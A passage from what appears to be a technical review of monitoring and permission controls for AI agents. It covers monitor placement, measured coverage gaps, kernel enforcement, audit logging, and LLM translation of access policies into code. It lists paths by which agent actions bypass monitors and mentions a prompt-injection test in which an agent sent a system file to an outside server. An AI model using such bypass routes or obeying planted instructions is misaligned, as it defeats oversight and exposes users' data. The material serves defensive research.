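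Even with perfect labels, the rule would restrict the support agent's legitimate work. An invoice's notes field is untrusted input, and the rest is sensitive data. After opening an invoice, the agent would already have two of the three properties, and sending an email or issuing a refund would add the third. The rule would stop the upload of 212 invoices at 10:24. It would also stop the 45-euro refund at 10:04 and the email with the customer's own invoice a minute later, unless a person approved each of them or the company split the work between sessions that exchange only checked data.

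## Measurements of which agent actions monitors can see

Elastic least privilege, like any other monitoring scheme, covers only the actions that pass through it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how many of an agent's actions reach a monitor.

### One file read, recorded in different places

A company can put a monitor in a gateway in front of the tool servers, inside the harness (the software that turns the model's text into tool calls), or in the operating system's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, processes and network connections. Programs access these through system calls.

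Suppose an agent reads the file `/data/r.txt`. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, set out what a monitor in each position could record.

| Position | Record of the file read | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A call to the tool `read_file` with the argument `/data/r.txt`, and the headers sent with it | Any read that doesn't travel through the gateway |
| Harness's permission check | The tool name, the argument, the session and the turn | Operations that start outside the harness's tool dispatch |
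| Policy engine inside the harness process | The value `/data/r.txt` | The tool name and the session |
| Kernel | The system call `openat` on `/data/r.txt`, the process that made it and that process's parent | The tool, the session and the file's contents |

A kernel monitor also records processes unrelated to the agent. If a backup program opens the same file as the agent, its system call looks much like the agent's.

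The best position for a monitor depends on the agent's work. The support agent issues a refund by sending a request to the billing system. A gateway can read the invoice number and amount in that request, but a kernel monitor records only a connection to the billing server, which looks the same whether the refund is 45 euros or 450. A coding agent mostly runs programs on the local machine, where a kernel monitor can record each program and each file it opens, while a gateway may receive nothing.

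### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can lead to an effect. Four are calls to tool servers, made over the web, through a pipe to a child process, through another local channel, or from inside another tool. In six more, the harness runs a function in its own memory, performs file or network operations directly, starts another program, opens its own network connection, contacts a helper program on the same machine, or delegates work to another agent.

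Two paths take effect later, through a process that keeps running after the call that started it ends or through a scheduled job. The last three are model output that the harness acts on without a tool call, requests in the tool protocol that aren't tool calls, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

They then worked out what eight designs would do with each path. An action is checked if its path crosses an enforcement point. It is prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks the path. If neither happens, the action bypasses the control. Some outcomes depend on how a company connects the parts.

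| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for web tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with other outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
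| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths bypass every design below the kernel: direct file and network operations by the harness process, helper programs on the same machine, scheduled jobs, processes that outlive their call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. A monitor in the kernel covers four of these, and it covers scheduled jobs only if they later reach a point it watches when they run. Its one blind spot is a tool that works purely in the harness's memory, but the harness's own checks cover that case.

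Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining designs below the kernel adds detail to the records but no coverage. That holds for these five paths but is too strong as a general claim. By their analysis, a company that blocked outgoing connections as well as running harness checks would stop direct network connections, which the harness checks alone let through.

The number of paths also doesn't measure how much of an agent's activity goes through them, because an agent might perform 99% of its actions through a single path. Toyoda and colleagues built the list of paths from the behaviour of real harnesses, in discussion with two AI models, and there is no proof that it is complete.

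### What the controls checked in practice

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions under each design. Seven are tool calls, and the other eight are file writes, program launches, direct network connections and uses of credentials. These actions don't correspond to the 15 paths. Software replayed them without a model, so differences between runs couldn't come from an agent choosing different actions.

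Before each run, the control had to refuse a test action and log the refusal. Without this step, a control that hadn't finished starting would look like one that the agent had bypassed. A separate kernel sensor, Tracee, recorded what happened on the machine. Toyoda and colleagues accepted a logged refusal as real only if Tracee's record showed that the action hadn't taken place.

When the gateway and the harness's own checks ran together, they checked all seven tool calls. In every run, the other eight actions took effect without any policy evaluation. The gateway with blocked outgoing connections stopped the two direct network actions, and the sensor confirmed this.

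The kernel test used ActPlane, a system that enforces rules inside the Linux kernel. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one program launch. All seven tool calls bypassed it, as did a network message of a type it doesn't monitor. The harness checks also covered seven actions, none of which ActPlane checked. On these results, running both would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't test that combination.

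A monitor in the kernel runs only at hooks, the points where its developers have attached code. The figure of 13 paths out of 15 describes what is possible from the kernel, while the figure of seven actions out of 15 reflects the hooks in one version of ActPlane. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues report trying.

The actions used only four of the 15 paths: web tool calls, tool calls through a pipe, direct operations and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 paths, which include four of the five that bypass everything below the kernel, come from analysis alone. An action also counts as "checked" whether or not the control made the right decision, so a gateway that approved every request would count as checking all of them. Judging whether a recorded action breaks a rule is a separate problem with its own experiments.

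Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified have narrow coverage. Gateways are the largest group, and hardly any products work in the kernel. The team ran only a handful of the products, so the classification relies mostly on source code and documentation.

### Joining the model's output to system calls

A system call shows what happened but not what the agent was trying to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the agent's intent by recording two streams of data and joining them. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. One set of programs records system calls and new processes. Another attaches to the agent's encryption library and reads the agent's decrypted exchanges with the model.

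AgentSight joins the streams using three signals:

- Process lineage links an action to the agent if the agent started the program responsible, directly or through other programs.
- Timing links an action to a model response that came just before it, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the model's response in the system calls that follow.

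If a model proposes compiling a certain file, and a program started by the agent opens that file 200 milliseconds later, the link between the proposal and the action is strong. The link is much weaker if a background process acts an hour later, because the process's lineage may be the only remaining evidence. A scheduled job lacks even that evidence, since the scheduler runs it outside the agent's family of processes. The paper's claim that these signals "definitively" establish cause is therefore too strong.

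A second language model then reads the joined trace and explains anything suspicious. In one test, an agent building a software project came across a planted instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model recognised the attack. In two other tests, it identified an agent stuck repeating a failed search, and delays among six coding agents that were waiting for locked files. These three demonstrations provide no detection or false alarm rates, so they can't show how many alerts a company would get in a normal week.

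AgentSight slowed an agent by 3.4% while the agent studied a code repository, 4.9% while it wrote code and 0.4% while it compiled code, an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with and without AgentSight, so the smallest of these differences could easily be noise.

### Enforcing rules in the kernel

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) can stop an action as well as record it. The researchers began by studying the instruction files that 64 software projects had written for their coding agents, and found 1,361 policy statements. About 45% concerned commands, files or connections that a kernel monitor could check. Checking another 38% would require reading the contents of files, and 17% concerned only how the agent should reason or communicate. More than half of the statements would therefore need some other check, even if a kernel monitor covered everything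 it could.

One rule requires an agent to run the tests before it commits code, which means saving a finished change to the project's history. A monitor that looks for the commit command in tool calls will miss a commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. ActPlane instead labels the agent's process, and the label spreads to the programs the process starts and the files it writes. When any labelled program tries to commit, ActPlane checks whether the tests have passed since the last edit.

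A rule can warn the agent, block the operation before it happens, or kill the program after it has acted. Each rule includes a written reason, so the agent learns why it was stopped and what to do instead. Agents can add rules for themselves and the agents they start, but they can't remove or weaken the rules they inherit. Restrictions can therefore only increase, which is also what makes automatic tightening safe for allow-only policies.

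Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other controls on 190 simulated coding sessions. The agent broke a rule in 114 of these and complied in 76. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each session ended correctly and reviewed a sample of its judgements.

| Control | Violations corrected, out of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly disrupted, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 |
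| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| Data-flow tracking at the tool level | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without written reasons | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane reached the correct outcome in 75.8% of sessions, compared with 45% to 49% for the controls that monitor tool calls. All the controls did about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's advantage came from violations inside scripts and other programs, where the tool-call monitors recorded nothing unusual.

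Without the written reasons, ActPlane still detected about 75% of the violations, but the agent went on to comply in only 31% of those cases, compared with 98% when it received the reasons. As in Ray's tests, the outcome depended partly on how the agent reacted to a refusal.

The 18 wrongly disrupted sessions are 24% of the compliant ones, and nearly all were disrupted because a translating model had written rules that were too broad. Letting the model revise its rules after seeing the violations those rules had missed raised detection from 77% to 95%. However, Zheng and colleagues reran only the missed sessions, so the test doesn't show whether the revised rules disrupted more legitimate work.

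In a second experiment, on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The 28 remaining failures included harmful messages, harmful file contents, and uploads or database changes made inside a separate service. The uploads and database changes match the weakness in Toyoda and colleagues' test, in which ActPlane missed the tool calls.

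The two papers tested different kinds of actions, which may explain why they can seem to disagree about how much a kernel monitor covers. Zheng and colleagues mainly tested commands and scripts on the local machine, which ActPlane's hooks are designed to catch, while almost half of the actions in Toyoda and colleagues' test were calls to tool servers. A company whose agents mostly use remote services should expect results closer to Toyoda and colleagues'.

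With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session and 6.5% to that of a demanding software build. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the overhead of handling a violation.

### What a usable trace contains

A monitor that receives every action can still record too little about each one. If the support agent's log contained only "refund issued, 10:04", nobody could check that refund against the declared policy without knowing several other facts.

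- **The agent and the user it was working for.** The policy lets each agent read only its own customers' invoices, so a shared service account isn't enough.
- **The task.** Reading 212 invoices looks very different if a manager has asked for a quarterly summary.
- **The policy version.** If the company raises the refund limit from 200 to 300 euros on Wednesday, a 250-euro refund on Tuesday was still a deviation.
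- **The arguments and the result.** The amount and invoice number show what the agent attempted, and the result shows whether the bank paid.
- **Any approval, with its time.** Without this, a refund that a manager approved looks the same as one that nobody approved.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran a monitor over existing agent records, which rarely included approvals and never included times. The monitor caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

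Shah and Kathrotia propose recording every transfer of information within an agent system, including transfers that involve no tool call. Long-running agents need this because the harness periodically shortens the model's working text to make room, which can remove a user's instructions. In one test they cite, the shortened versions kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. If an agent then breaks a constraint, a list of tool calls won't show whether that constraint was still in the model's working text.

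In their design, the harness writes the records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Each record notes who acted, on whose authority, how many times the agent has used an approval, which inputs led to which outputs, and which checks ran. The records go to a store that the agent can't modify. Each record also contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous record. If someone changes or deletes an earlier record, the hashes no longer match.

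A hash chain protects existing records but can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that unlogged channels and flooding the log with events remain open problems. They also assume an honest operator, since anyone who can rewrite the whole store can recompute the hashes.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 multi-step runs and planted a fault in half of them. Their full records exposed 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7%. Records in a common tracing format exposed 23.3% and wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless runs, largely because they contained no durable approvals. But Shah and Kathrotia chose the types of fault themselves, and those types closely match the fields they had added to their records. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary logs omit useful information, but much weaker evidence of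 what the design would catch in a real company.

Recording adds very little overhead. Most records took 12 to 22 microseconds to write, and a thousand of them fill about half a megabyte. Checks that need another model call add far more overhead, and screenshots from agents that operate a computer's display take much more space.

A detailed trace also creates a privacy problem. The support agent's trace would contain customers' invoices, so anyone who can read it can read the data that the policy is supposed to protect. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes in the main record and keeping the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or has its own access controls.

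### An unfinished logging standard

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces as it runs. A shared format for agents would let one monitor read records from different harnesses. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, and the model. Recording the model's instructions and messages is optional, so a company that keeps the default settings may not record what the user asked for.

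These conventions are still in development. Greptime (2026) warned in May that field names could change and that the project had announced no date for a stable version. In June the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

Shah and Kathrotia find that the format covers times, roles and tool-call identifiers but omits several fields they consider necessary, such as how trustworthy an input is and how often the agent has used an approval. The format can carry their own records as additional fields. A company could add the policy version and the user in the same way, as long as it notes which version of the conventions it followed.

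### What an empty deviation report shows

Suppose the support agent's monitor checked 10,000 calls last month and found no deviations. If the monitor never misses one and the calls are independent, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 calls of that kind are deviations. This limit doesn't cover actions that never reached the monitor. With the harness and gateway in Toyoda and colleagues' test, eight of the 15 actions would have been missing from the report, whether or not they broke a rule. Since a blocked agent may try another route, a strict monitor with poor coverage could shift deviations to routes it doesn't record.

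Actions that the monitor misses also cause errors in automatic permission adjustment. If the agent writes files through a path that the monitor doesn't cover, its permission to write files will look unused, and the monitor may remove that permission. The monitor might also respond to a suspicious upload by disabling the upload tool at the gateway. If the agent's code can still open its own connection to the outside service, uploads could continue without appearing in the log.

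A deviation report should therefore state which paths the monitor covers, how they were tested, and which version of the control was running. The company can also block paths it doesn't need, which is simpler than monitoring them. For example, the support agent may have no reason to open its own network connections. The company should repeat the tests after each update to the harness or the operating system. ActPlane failed to load on two kernel versions, so an ordinary update could leave a company with no kernel monitor and empty deviation reports. Regularly attempting a forbidden action and checking that the control blocks it would reveal the problem.

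## Experiments on translating written rules into permission formats and back

Even a monitor that records every action needs a policy that a program can evaluate. Researchers have been using language models to translate companies' written policies into code. An error in the translation affects every later decision. If the code permits more than the written rule, the policy engine will approve actions that break the rule, and the deviation report will not list them. Systems such as ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents to check what agents do, depend on this translation. Other systems derive permissions from logs or from the task instead.

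### One rule on its way to code

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a typical pipeline that produces Rego, the policy language of the widely used engine Open Policy Agent (OPA). Here is how it would handle one of the support agent's rules, "The support agent may read its own customers' invoices."

1. **Find the rule.** A model decides whether the sentence is an access rule at all, replaces pronouns with names and splits compound sentences. A sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them becomes two rules.
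2. **Find its parts.** Here the decision is "allow", the subject is the support agent, the action is reading and the resource is an invoice. The condition is that the invoice belongs to one of the agent's own customers. The pipeline also looks for a purpose, which this sentence doesn't give.
3. **Map the parts to the organisation's attributes.** The pipeline compares them with a schema, a list of the values that the organisation's systems recognise. The company's database may have no attribute called "own customer". It might have `assigned_agent`, the agent now responsible for the customer, and `created_by`, the agent who issued the invoice. Both look plausible, but only `assigned_agent` fits the rule.
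4. **Generate the code.** The result might look like this:

```
package invoices

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.subject.role == "support_agent"
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.type == "invoice"
    input.resource.assigned_agent == input.subject.id
}
```

All four conditions must hold. The last one compares the agent assigned to the invoice with the agent making the request.

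5. **Lint and compile.** A linter looks for style problems and common mistakes, and OPA's own checker confirms that the code is valid. The model gets any complaints back and tries again.
6. **Test.** The pipeline writes requests that the policy should allow and requests that it should refuse, and runs them.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) adds a step that translates the policy back into English. The code above might become "A support agent may read an invoice if that agent is assigned to it." The policy's owner can compare this with the original sentence without knowing Rego.

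### An error that compiles

If the model leaves out the last condition, the remaining code is still valid and passes the linter, but it lets every support agent read every invoice.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) lists four errors that compilers can't detect. A model may drop a condition, or replace a particular person, such as "the assigned nurse", with everyone who has that role. It may translate a prohibition without writing an active deny rule. It may also omit the default, so that OPA returns "undefined" instead of a refusal when no rule applies. Some applications treat "undefined" as permission.

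If the model lost the condition while finding the rule's parts, the generated tests will omit it too. One test might check whether a support agent can read an invoice, and another whether a warehouse clerk can. The faulty code passes both. Only a test in which a support agent requests an invoice belonging to another agent's customer would expose the error.

A policy can therefore compile but fail its tests, or pass them and still not express what its author intended. Published experiments differ in whether they measured compilation, test results or agreement with the author's intent. *LMN* (Sonune, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested an early model, and *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) combined a newer model with a solver, a program that can prove facts about logical formulas.

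| Work | Compiles? | Passes tests? | Means what the author meant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonune and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Only similarity to a reference text |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, Prose2Policy | Measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, structured decomposition | Measured | Measured | Only whether certain conditions were present, in a few rules |
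| Habib and colleagues | Measured | Measured against the compiled policy | Measured by the authors' own marking |
| Vatsa and colleagues | Measured | Measured on requests taken from requirements documents | Measured against reference policies |

### Ten sentences in, ten rules out

LMN sends a company's rules to GPT-3.5 and asks for a list of attributes and values in a fixed format. In one version, the model also receives a list of the organisation's attributes, while in the other it infers them. Sonune and colleagues tried six prompts on twenty samples each. With the best prompt, the model extracted all six attributes correctly every time, and with some of the others it extracted none.

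They then compared LMN's output with reference texts using text-similarity scores. On rules from six real case studies, one of these, BERTScore, was close to its maximum of 1.

Similarity is a poor measure of whether an access rule is right, as the paper's own sample shows. LMN received ten sentences and returned ten rules, but the version with the attribute list left out a sentence that let non-faculty staff use the payroll system on weekdays. In its place is a rule that allows GRAs (presumably graduate research assistants) to use System 8 at weekends. The next rule denies them that access, as the original text did. Changing "Deny" to "Allow" reverses a rule but barely changes its similarity to the reference. Counting the rules would also miss the error, since the total is correct.

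Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5, though a similarity score would be just as bad at detecting them. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models easily write valid policies and do well on simple specifications, but need carefully structured prompts to be precise. Later work also found this pattern.

### Compile rates and generated tests

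Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran Prose2Policy on 485 access rules from ACRE, a standard dataset. The pipeline accepted 389 of the rules and produced code that compiled for 371 of those. They report a compile rate of 95.3%, which counts only the accepted rules. The rate across all 485 rules is 76%.

Of the 371 compiled policies, 305 (82.2%) passed a test requiring them to allow a particular request, and 367 (98.9%) passed a test requiring them to refuse one. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a policy that refuses everything would pass every refusal test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy mostly blame the failures on the software that wrote the tests. This has some support, since the pass rate for the first kind of test fell from 82.2% to 62.1% when fixed rules wrote the tests instead of a model. But a pass rate that can change by 20 points with the choice of test writer is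 a poor measure of the policies.

Their later paper compares an improved pipeline with a single prompt to the same Claude model. They used 372 ACRE rules whose annotations named a subject, an action and a resource. A policy counted as correct only if it compiled and passed the linter and both kinds of test. The pipeline got 50.3% right and the single prompt 15.3%.

Most of that gap comes from the single prompt returning no code for 295 of the 372 rules. On the 77 for which it did return code, the pipeline got 90.9% right and the single prompt 74.0%. The pipeline rejected 166 rules because it couldn't identify a subject, action or resource, although the dataset had all three. Rejecting these rules is safer than mistranslating them, as long as someone is notified.

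Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also checked whether the code for those 77 rules contained the conditions that mattered most for security.

| Required in the code | Rules | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An active deny rule | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| An ownership condition ("their own records") | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A status condition ("pending prescriptions") | 9 | 5 | 9 |

These samples are far too small to give reliable rates, but the single prompt left out the ownership or status condition in 7 of 14 cases, which is enough to rule out using it unchecked. The paper claims that its safeguards reduced these errors to zero, but one of the eight prohibitions still lacked an active deny rule. Under OPA's usual default, the engine refuses anything that no rule allows, so such a prohibition works until someone adds a broader rule that allows the request.

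The safeguards search the original sentence for phrases such as "their own" or "pending" and check that the code has a matching condition. This is sensible for phrases the programmers anticipated, but it doesn't yet cover others, such as "during business hours". It could also make the support agent's rule too strict. The sample condition for ownership requires the person making the request to own the resource. If an invoice's owner is the customer, as may well be the case, the agent couldn't read any invoices. Its users would notice that error quickly, but they would be unlikely to report having too much access.

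Another problem with this version is that the pipeline adjusts the tests to fit the conditions in the generated code. It fills in the "allow" test until the request meets every condition and, if necessary, changes the "refuse" test until the request breaks one. The faulty invoice rule would pass both tests because neither checks the condition it omits. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure doesn't show that a policy matches its author's intent, and they plan to generate tests independently of the code.

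### Comparing each rule with its sentence

Habib and colleagues measured meaning more directly. Their system translates sentences into Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a NIST standard that stores a policy as a graph. Users and resources are points in the graph, and the connections between them record permissions, prohibitions and group memberships. NGAC also has obligations, which are actions the system must take after certain events.

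For each sentence, the model fills in a template that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource, and under which condition. As the model writes, a grammar blocks any output that doesn't fit the template. An ordinary program, not the model, then builds the graph and links every rule to its source sentence.

They tested this on 714 sentences from public documents about health records, course registration and conference management, using Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download. Every output compiled with the grammar, compared with 95.5% without it. The grammar made almost no difference to how often the output matched the reference rules exactly (44.5% with it and 44.1% without), so it corrected the format but not the model's misreadings of the sentences.

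An exact match is too strict a test, because one sentence often has several correct translations. Habib and colleagues therefore graded each output against its sentence, without knowing which system produced it. They judged 95.7% faithful, compared with 83.9% to 90.3% for the other systems they graded, but found only 77.0% free of any problem.

The difference between 95.7% and 77.0% matters for access control because the higher figure counts outputs with a "minor problem" as faithful, and one kind of minor problem was a name that is too general. For example, if a sentence lets someone view upcoming appointments but the rule covers all appointments, the rule grants more access than the sentence did. It isn't clear how many of the 133 minor problems were of this kind. The authors also marked the outputs themselves, in a single pass with help from a language model, so the 95.7% would benefit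 from independent confirmation.

There were 31 outright errors. In 18 of them, the output lost a permission or duty and recorded only that one thing contains another. In seven, it gave an obligation the wrong trigger, and in four it dropped a condition, as in the invoice example.

To find such errors automatically, Habib and colleagues turn each rule back into English with a fixed template. A second model call then judges whether the source sentence states that rule, and a few simple checks look for cases the judge can't detect. These steps flagged 75 of the 714 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 errors. Another 25 flagged sentences were correct.

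A reviewer would look at about a tenth of the sentences, and five errors would remain among the other 639. That is a good result overall, but three of those five errors were dropped conditions, and the judge missed them out of only four in total. The judge's instructions may explain this, since they mainly cover whether the rule names the same resource as the sentence. In a separate test, the judge found 94.6% of 650 errors the researchers had planted. None of the six kinds of planted error was a dropped condition, so this test doesn't measure how well the judge catches the error that most often widens access.

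A judge from a different model family found 24 of the 31 errors. Using both judges together reduced the number of undetected errors from five to four, a small improvement that would be expected if the same sentences are difficult for both models.

### Solvers and approved boundaries

Vatsa and colleagues point out that software can't find these mistakes unaided, because they depend on what the policy is meant to be. A memory error crashes a program, so a tool can detect it without a description of what the program should do. But one user reading another's record is a fault only if some policy forbids it. AutoCedar therefore builds a precise statement of the intended policy before any model writes the final code.

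The statement consists of floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. These ceilings come from the written requirements, unlike the fixed ones in elastic least privilege. For the invoice rule, the floor would require the policy to let an agent read an invoice assigned to it, and the ceiling would forbid reading any other invoice.

A model drafts the policy in Cedar, and Cedar's symbolic compiler turns it into logical formulas. A solver can then check the draft against the floors and ceilings for every possible request, whereas a test covers only the requests someone thought of. If the draft lacks the assignment condition, the solver returns a counterexample, such as agent 7 reading an invoice assigned to agent 9. AutoCedar passes the counterexample to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy, and the cycle repeats.

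A person or another model must approve the pieces from which AutoCedar calculates the floors and ceilings, reviewing them one at a time next to their source sentences. AutoCedar also generates questions about details the document leaves unclear. In the paper's example, band members may download the tracks of an album and "the producer may also download any track". That could mean that the producer needn't be in the band, or that only a band member who is also the producer qualifies. AutoCedar also generates a question if a document lists who may download tracks without saying whether the list is complete.

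In 178 of 200 cases (89%), AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as an independent reference policy. When the same model wrote Cedar directly, its policy matched the reference in 132 cases (66%). Vatsa and colleagues also tested 316 requests taken from documents about healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided only 109 correctly. These tests are more demanding than checking whether a policy compiles, and they suggest that a model working alone still isn't reliable enough to write permissions. *RAISE* (2026) uses a similar symbolic comparison to train models to write better Cedar.

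AutoCedar also satisfied the formal target in all 221 tasks of its authors' own benchmark, but each task supplied that target. The 22 failures among the 200 reference cases are more informative because in those cases the system had to interpret the requirements itself.

A solver can't detect a mistake in the approved boundary. If the vocabulary contains only a role called "band member", a member of any band can download the album, and every later check will pass because no term distinguishes one band from another. The same problem would occur if the company's schema had a role called "support agent" but no record of which customers belong to which agent. AutoCedar also doesn't check actions that the requirements never mention. If deletion were one of these, and the model added a rule allowing agents to delete invoices, none of the floors or ceilings would rule it out.

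### From the policy to the credential

Correct policy code can still lose its restrictions when a system turns it into credentials. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a separate obligation. In their example of the summary meant only for Alice, the policy was right, but the token carried a general permission to send mail. That broke their condition that everything the controls make possible, α(E(M(P))), must be something that the approved policy permits, ⟦P⟧. If D again stands for the actions that the written rules permit, a complete translation needs

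α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧ ⊆ D

The faulty invoice rule breaks the right-hand part of the chain, because the code permits more than the sentence does. The general mail token breaks the left-hand part, and testing the code won't reveal this.

Habib and colleagues loaded their compiled policies into the Policy Machine, NIST's own software for NGAC, and sent it 390 access requests. It gave the expected answer to all of them. But the Policy Machine can't check conditions, so the export had turned them into comments, and permissions meant for certain circumstances applied at all times. This made 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) too broad. The test didn't reveal the problem because the expected answers ignored the conditions too. The researchers recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions and lets the application check them. With that export, the Policy Machine refused 23 of the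 requests it had previously granted.

Zhou and Zhang suggest describing each tool by an "effect contract", which lists the data it may read, the recipients it may send data to and the changes it may make. A program could then compare a call's possible effects with the policy before the call runs. The contracts would need updating whenever a tool changed. If a spreadsheet tool started forwarding its contents to an outside service, it might violate the policy even though its name and arguments stayed the same.

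### How AC4A maps calls to permissions

AC4A, the system by Sharma and Grossman, implements such a mapping. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. For example, a calendar might divide years into months and months into days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action.

When an agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. A request for all events between 1 and 31 January 2024 needs

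`Year(2024)::Month(January), read`

AC4A subtracts everything the agent's current permissions cover. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. In a demonstration, a user let an agent read the calendar for June 2026. AC4A then refused the agent's requests to read July and to add an event on 29 June, the latter because the agent had no permission to create events.

The same permissions work when an agent uses a web browser. A configuration file links parts of each page to resources and actions, and AC4A hides whatever the agent isn't allowed to see or use. Parts that the file doesn't mention stay visible. If a calendar site changed its layout, an outdated file could expose events without producing an error.

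AC4A relies entirely on these mappings being correct, but it is easy to get one wrong. The paper's sample function for a calendar looks for words such as "create", "add", "update" and "edit" in the name of a call, and treats everything else as reading. If the calendar had a call named `delete_event`, an agent with read permission could use it to delete events. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these mappings the system's biggest practical limitation.

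A tree of customers and invoices could express the support agent's reading rule naturally. The refund rule is harder to express. AC4A can't yet compare amounts, so a 200-euro limit would need separate entries for refunds below and above it. Habib and colleagues' template can't express quantities at all. The company would need a language like Cedar or Rego for this rule, even though "up to 200 euros" looks like the simplest of the three rules.

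### Carrying limits to other services

The mail server in the earlier example never received the restriction to Alice. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that would carry such limits. It would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "log in with" buttons. The credential would identify the agent and the person it works for, and list what that person has allowed it to do. An outside service could verify this information by checking the credential's cryptographic signature.

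Under this proposal, users would state permissions in ordinary language, and software would turn them into detailed access rules that an auditor can inspect. The same rules would apply whether the agent sends web requests, operates a computer's screen or communicates with another agent. A limit written only in the agent's prompt does not carry over to the services the agent contacts, because they never receive it.

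In one of the paper's examples, an agent helps a doctor with diagnoses but can't process video. The patient portal treats it as a doctor and gives it the full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard warning, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

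A signature would show who issued the permissions and that nobody had altered them. A mistranslated rule would still reach the mail server with a valid signature, because signing doesn't check whether the permissions match what the user meant.

### Reading permissions back in English

Translating permissions into English could let people check rules that they couldn't have written. AC4A can display an agent's current permissions as sentences. A user can also type a request such as "grant access to calendar for July", and a model proposes a formal permission for the user to confirm or change. That request doesn't specify a year, so it could mean July 2026 or July of every year, and AC4A can express either. If a summary said only "may read your July calendar", the user couldn't tell which permission it described.

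Sharma and Grossman describe these features as part of AC4A's prototype interface, but they created the permissions in their case studies by hand and didn't measure whether people notice wrong ones. Habib and colleagues measured how well a language model, rather than the human reviewers in their design, compares a rule with its sentence. Their figure of 26 errors out of 31 therefore doesn't show how well a policy owner reading summaries would do.

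People will probably miss omissions, because a sentence like "Support agents may read invoices" is true of the company and looks sensible, and nothing in it draws attention to the missing words. Showing the original sentence alongside it should help. A concrete question might help more, such as "May agent 7 read an invoice that belongs to agent 9's customer?" A solver can produce the case, and the owner can answer without knowing how the rule is written.

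How the software writes the summary also matters. A fixed template can only restate what is in the rule. A model that is given the original sentence might put the missing condition back into the summary, and the owner would then approve a condition that the code lacks. Round trips give some idea of how much gets lost. Vatsa and colleagues cite an earlier test in which round trips produced policies equivalent to the originals in 45.8% of cases for ordinary models and 93.7% for models that reason before answering.

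A list that describes each permission accurately can still be misleading, because permissions can overlap. Suppose an agent may read the calendar for October 2026, and the user later lets it read all of 2026. AC4A will show both permissions. If the user removes the October permission, the agent can still read October because the 2026 permission covers it. An automatic system that revoked the October permission would record that it had reduced the agent's access, when the access had not changed.

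### Speed, ambiguity and sign-off

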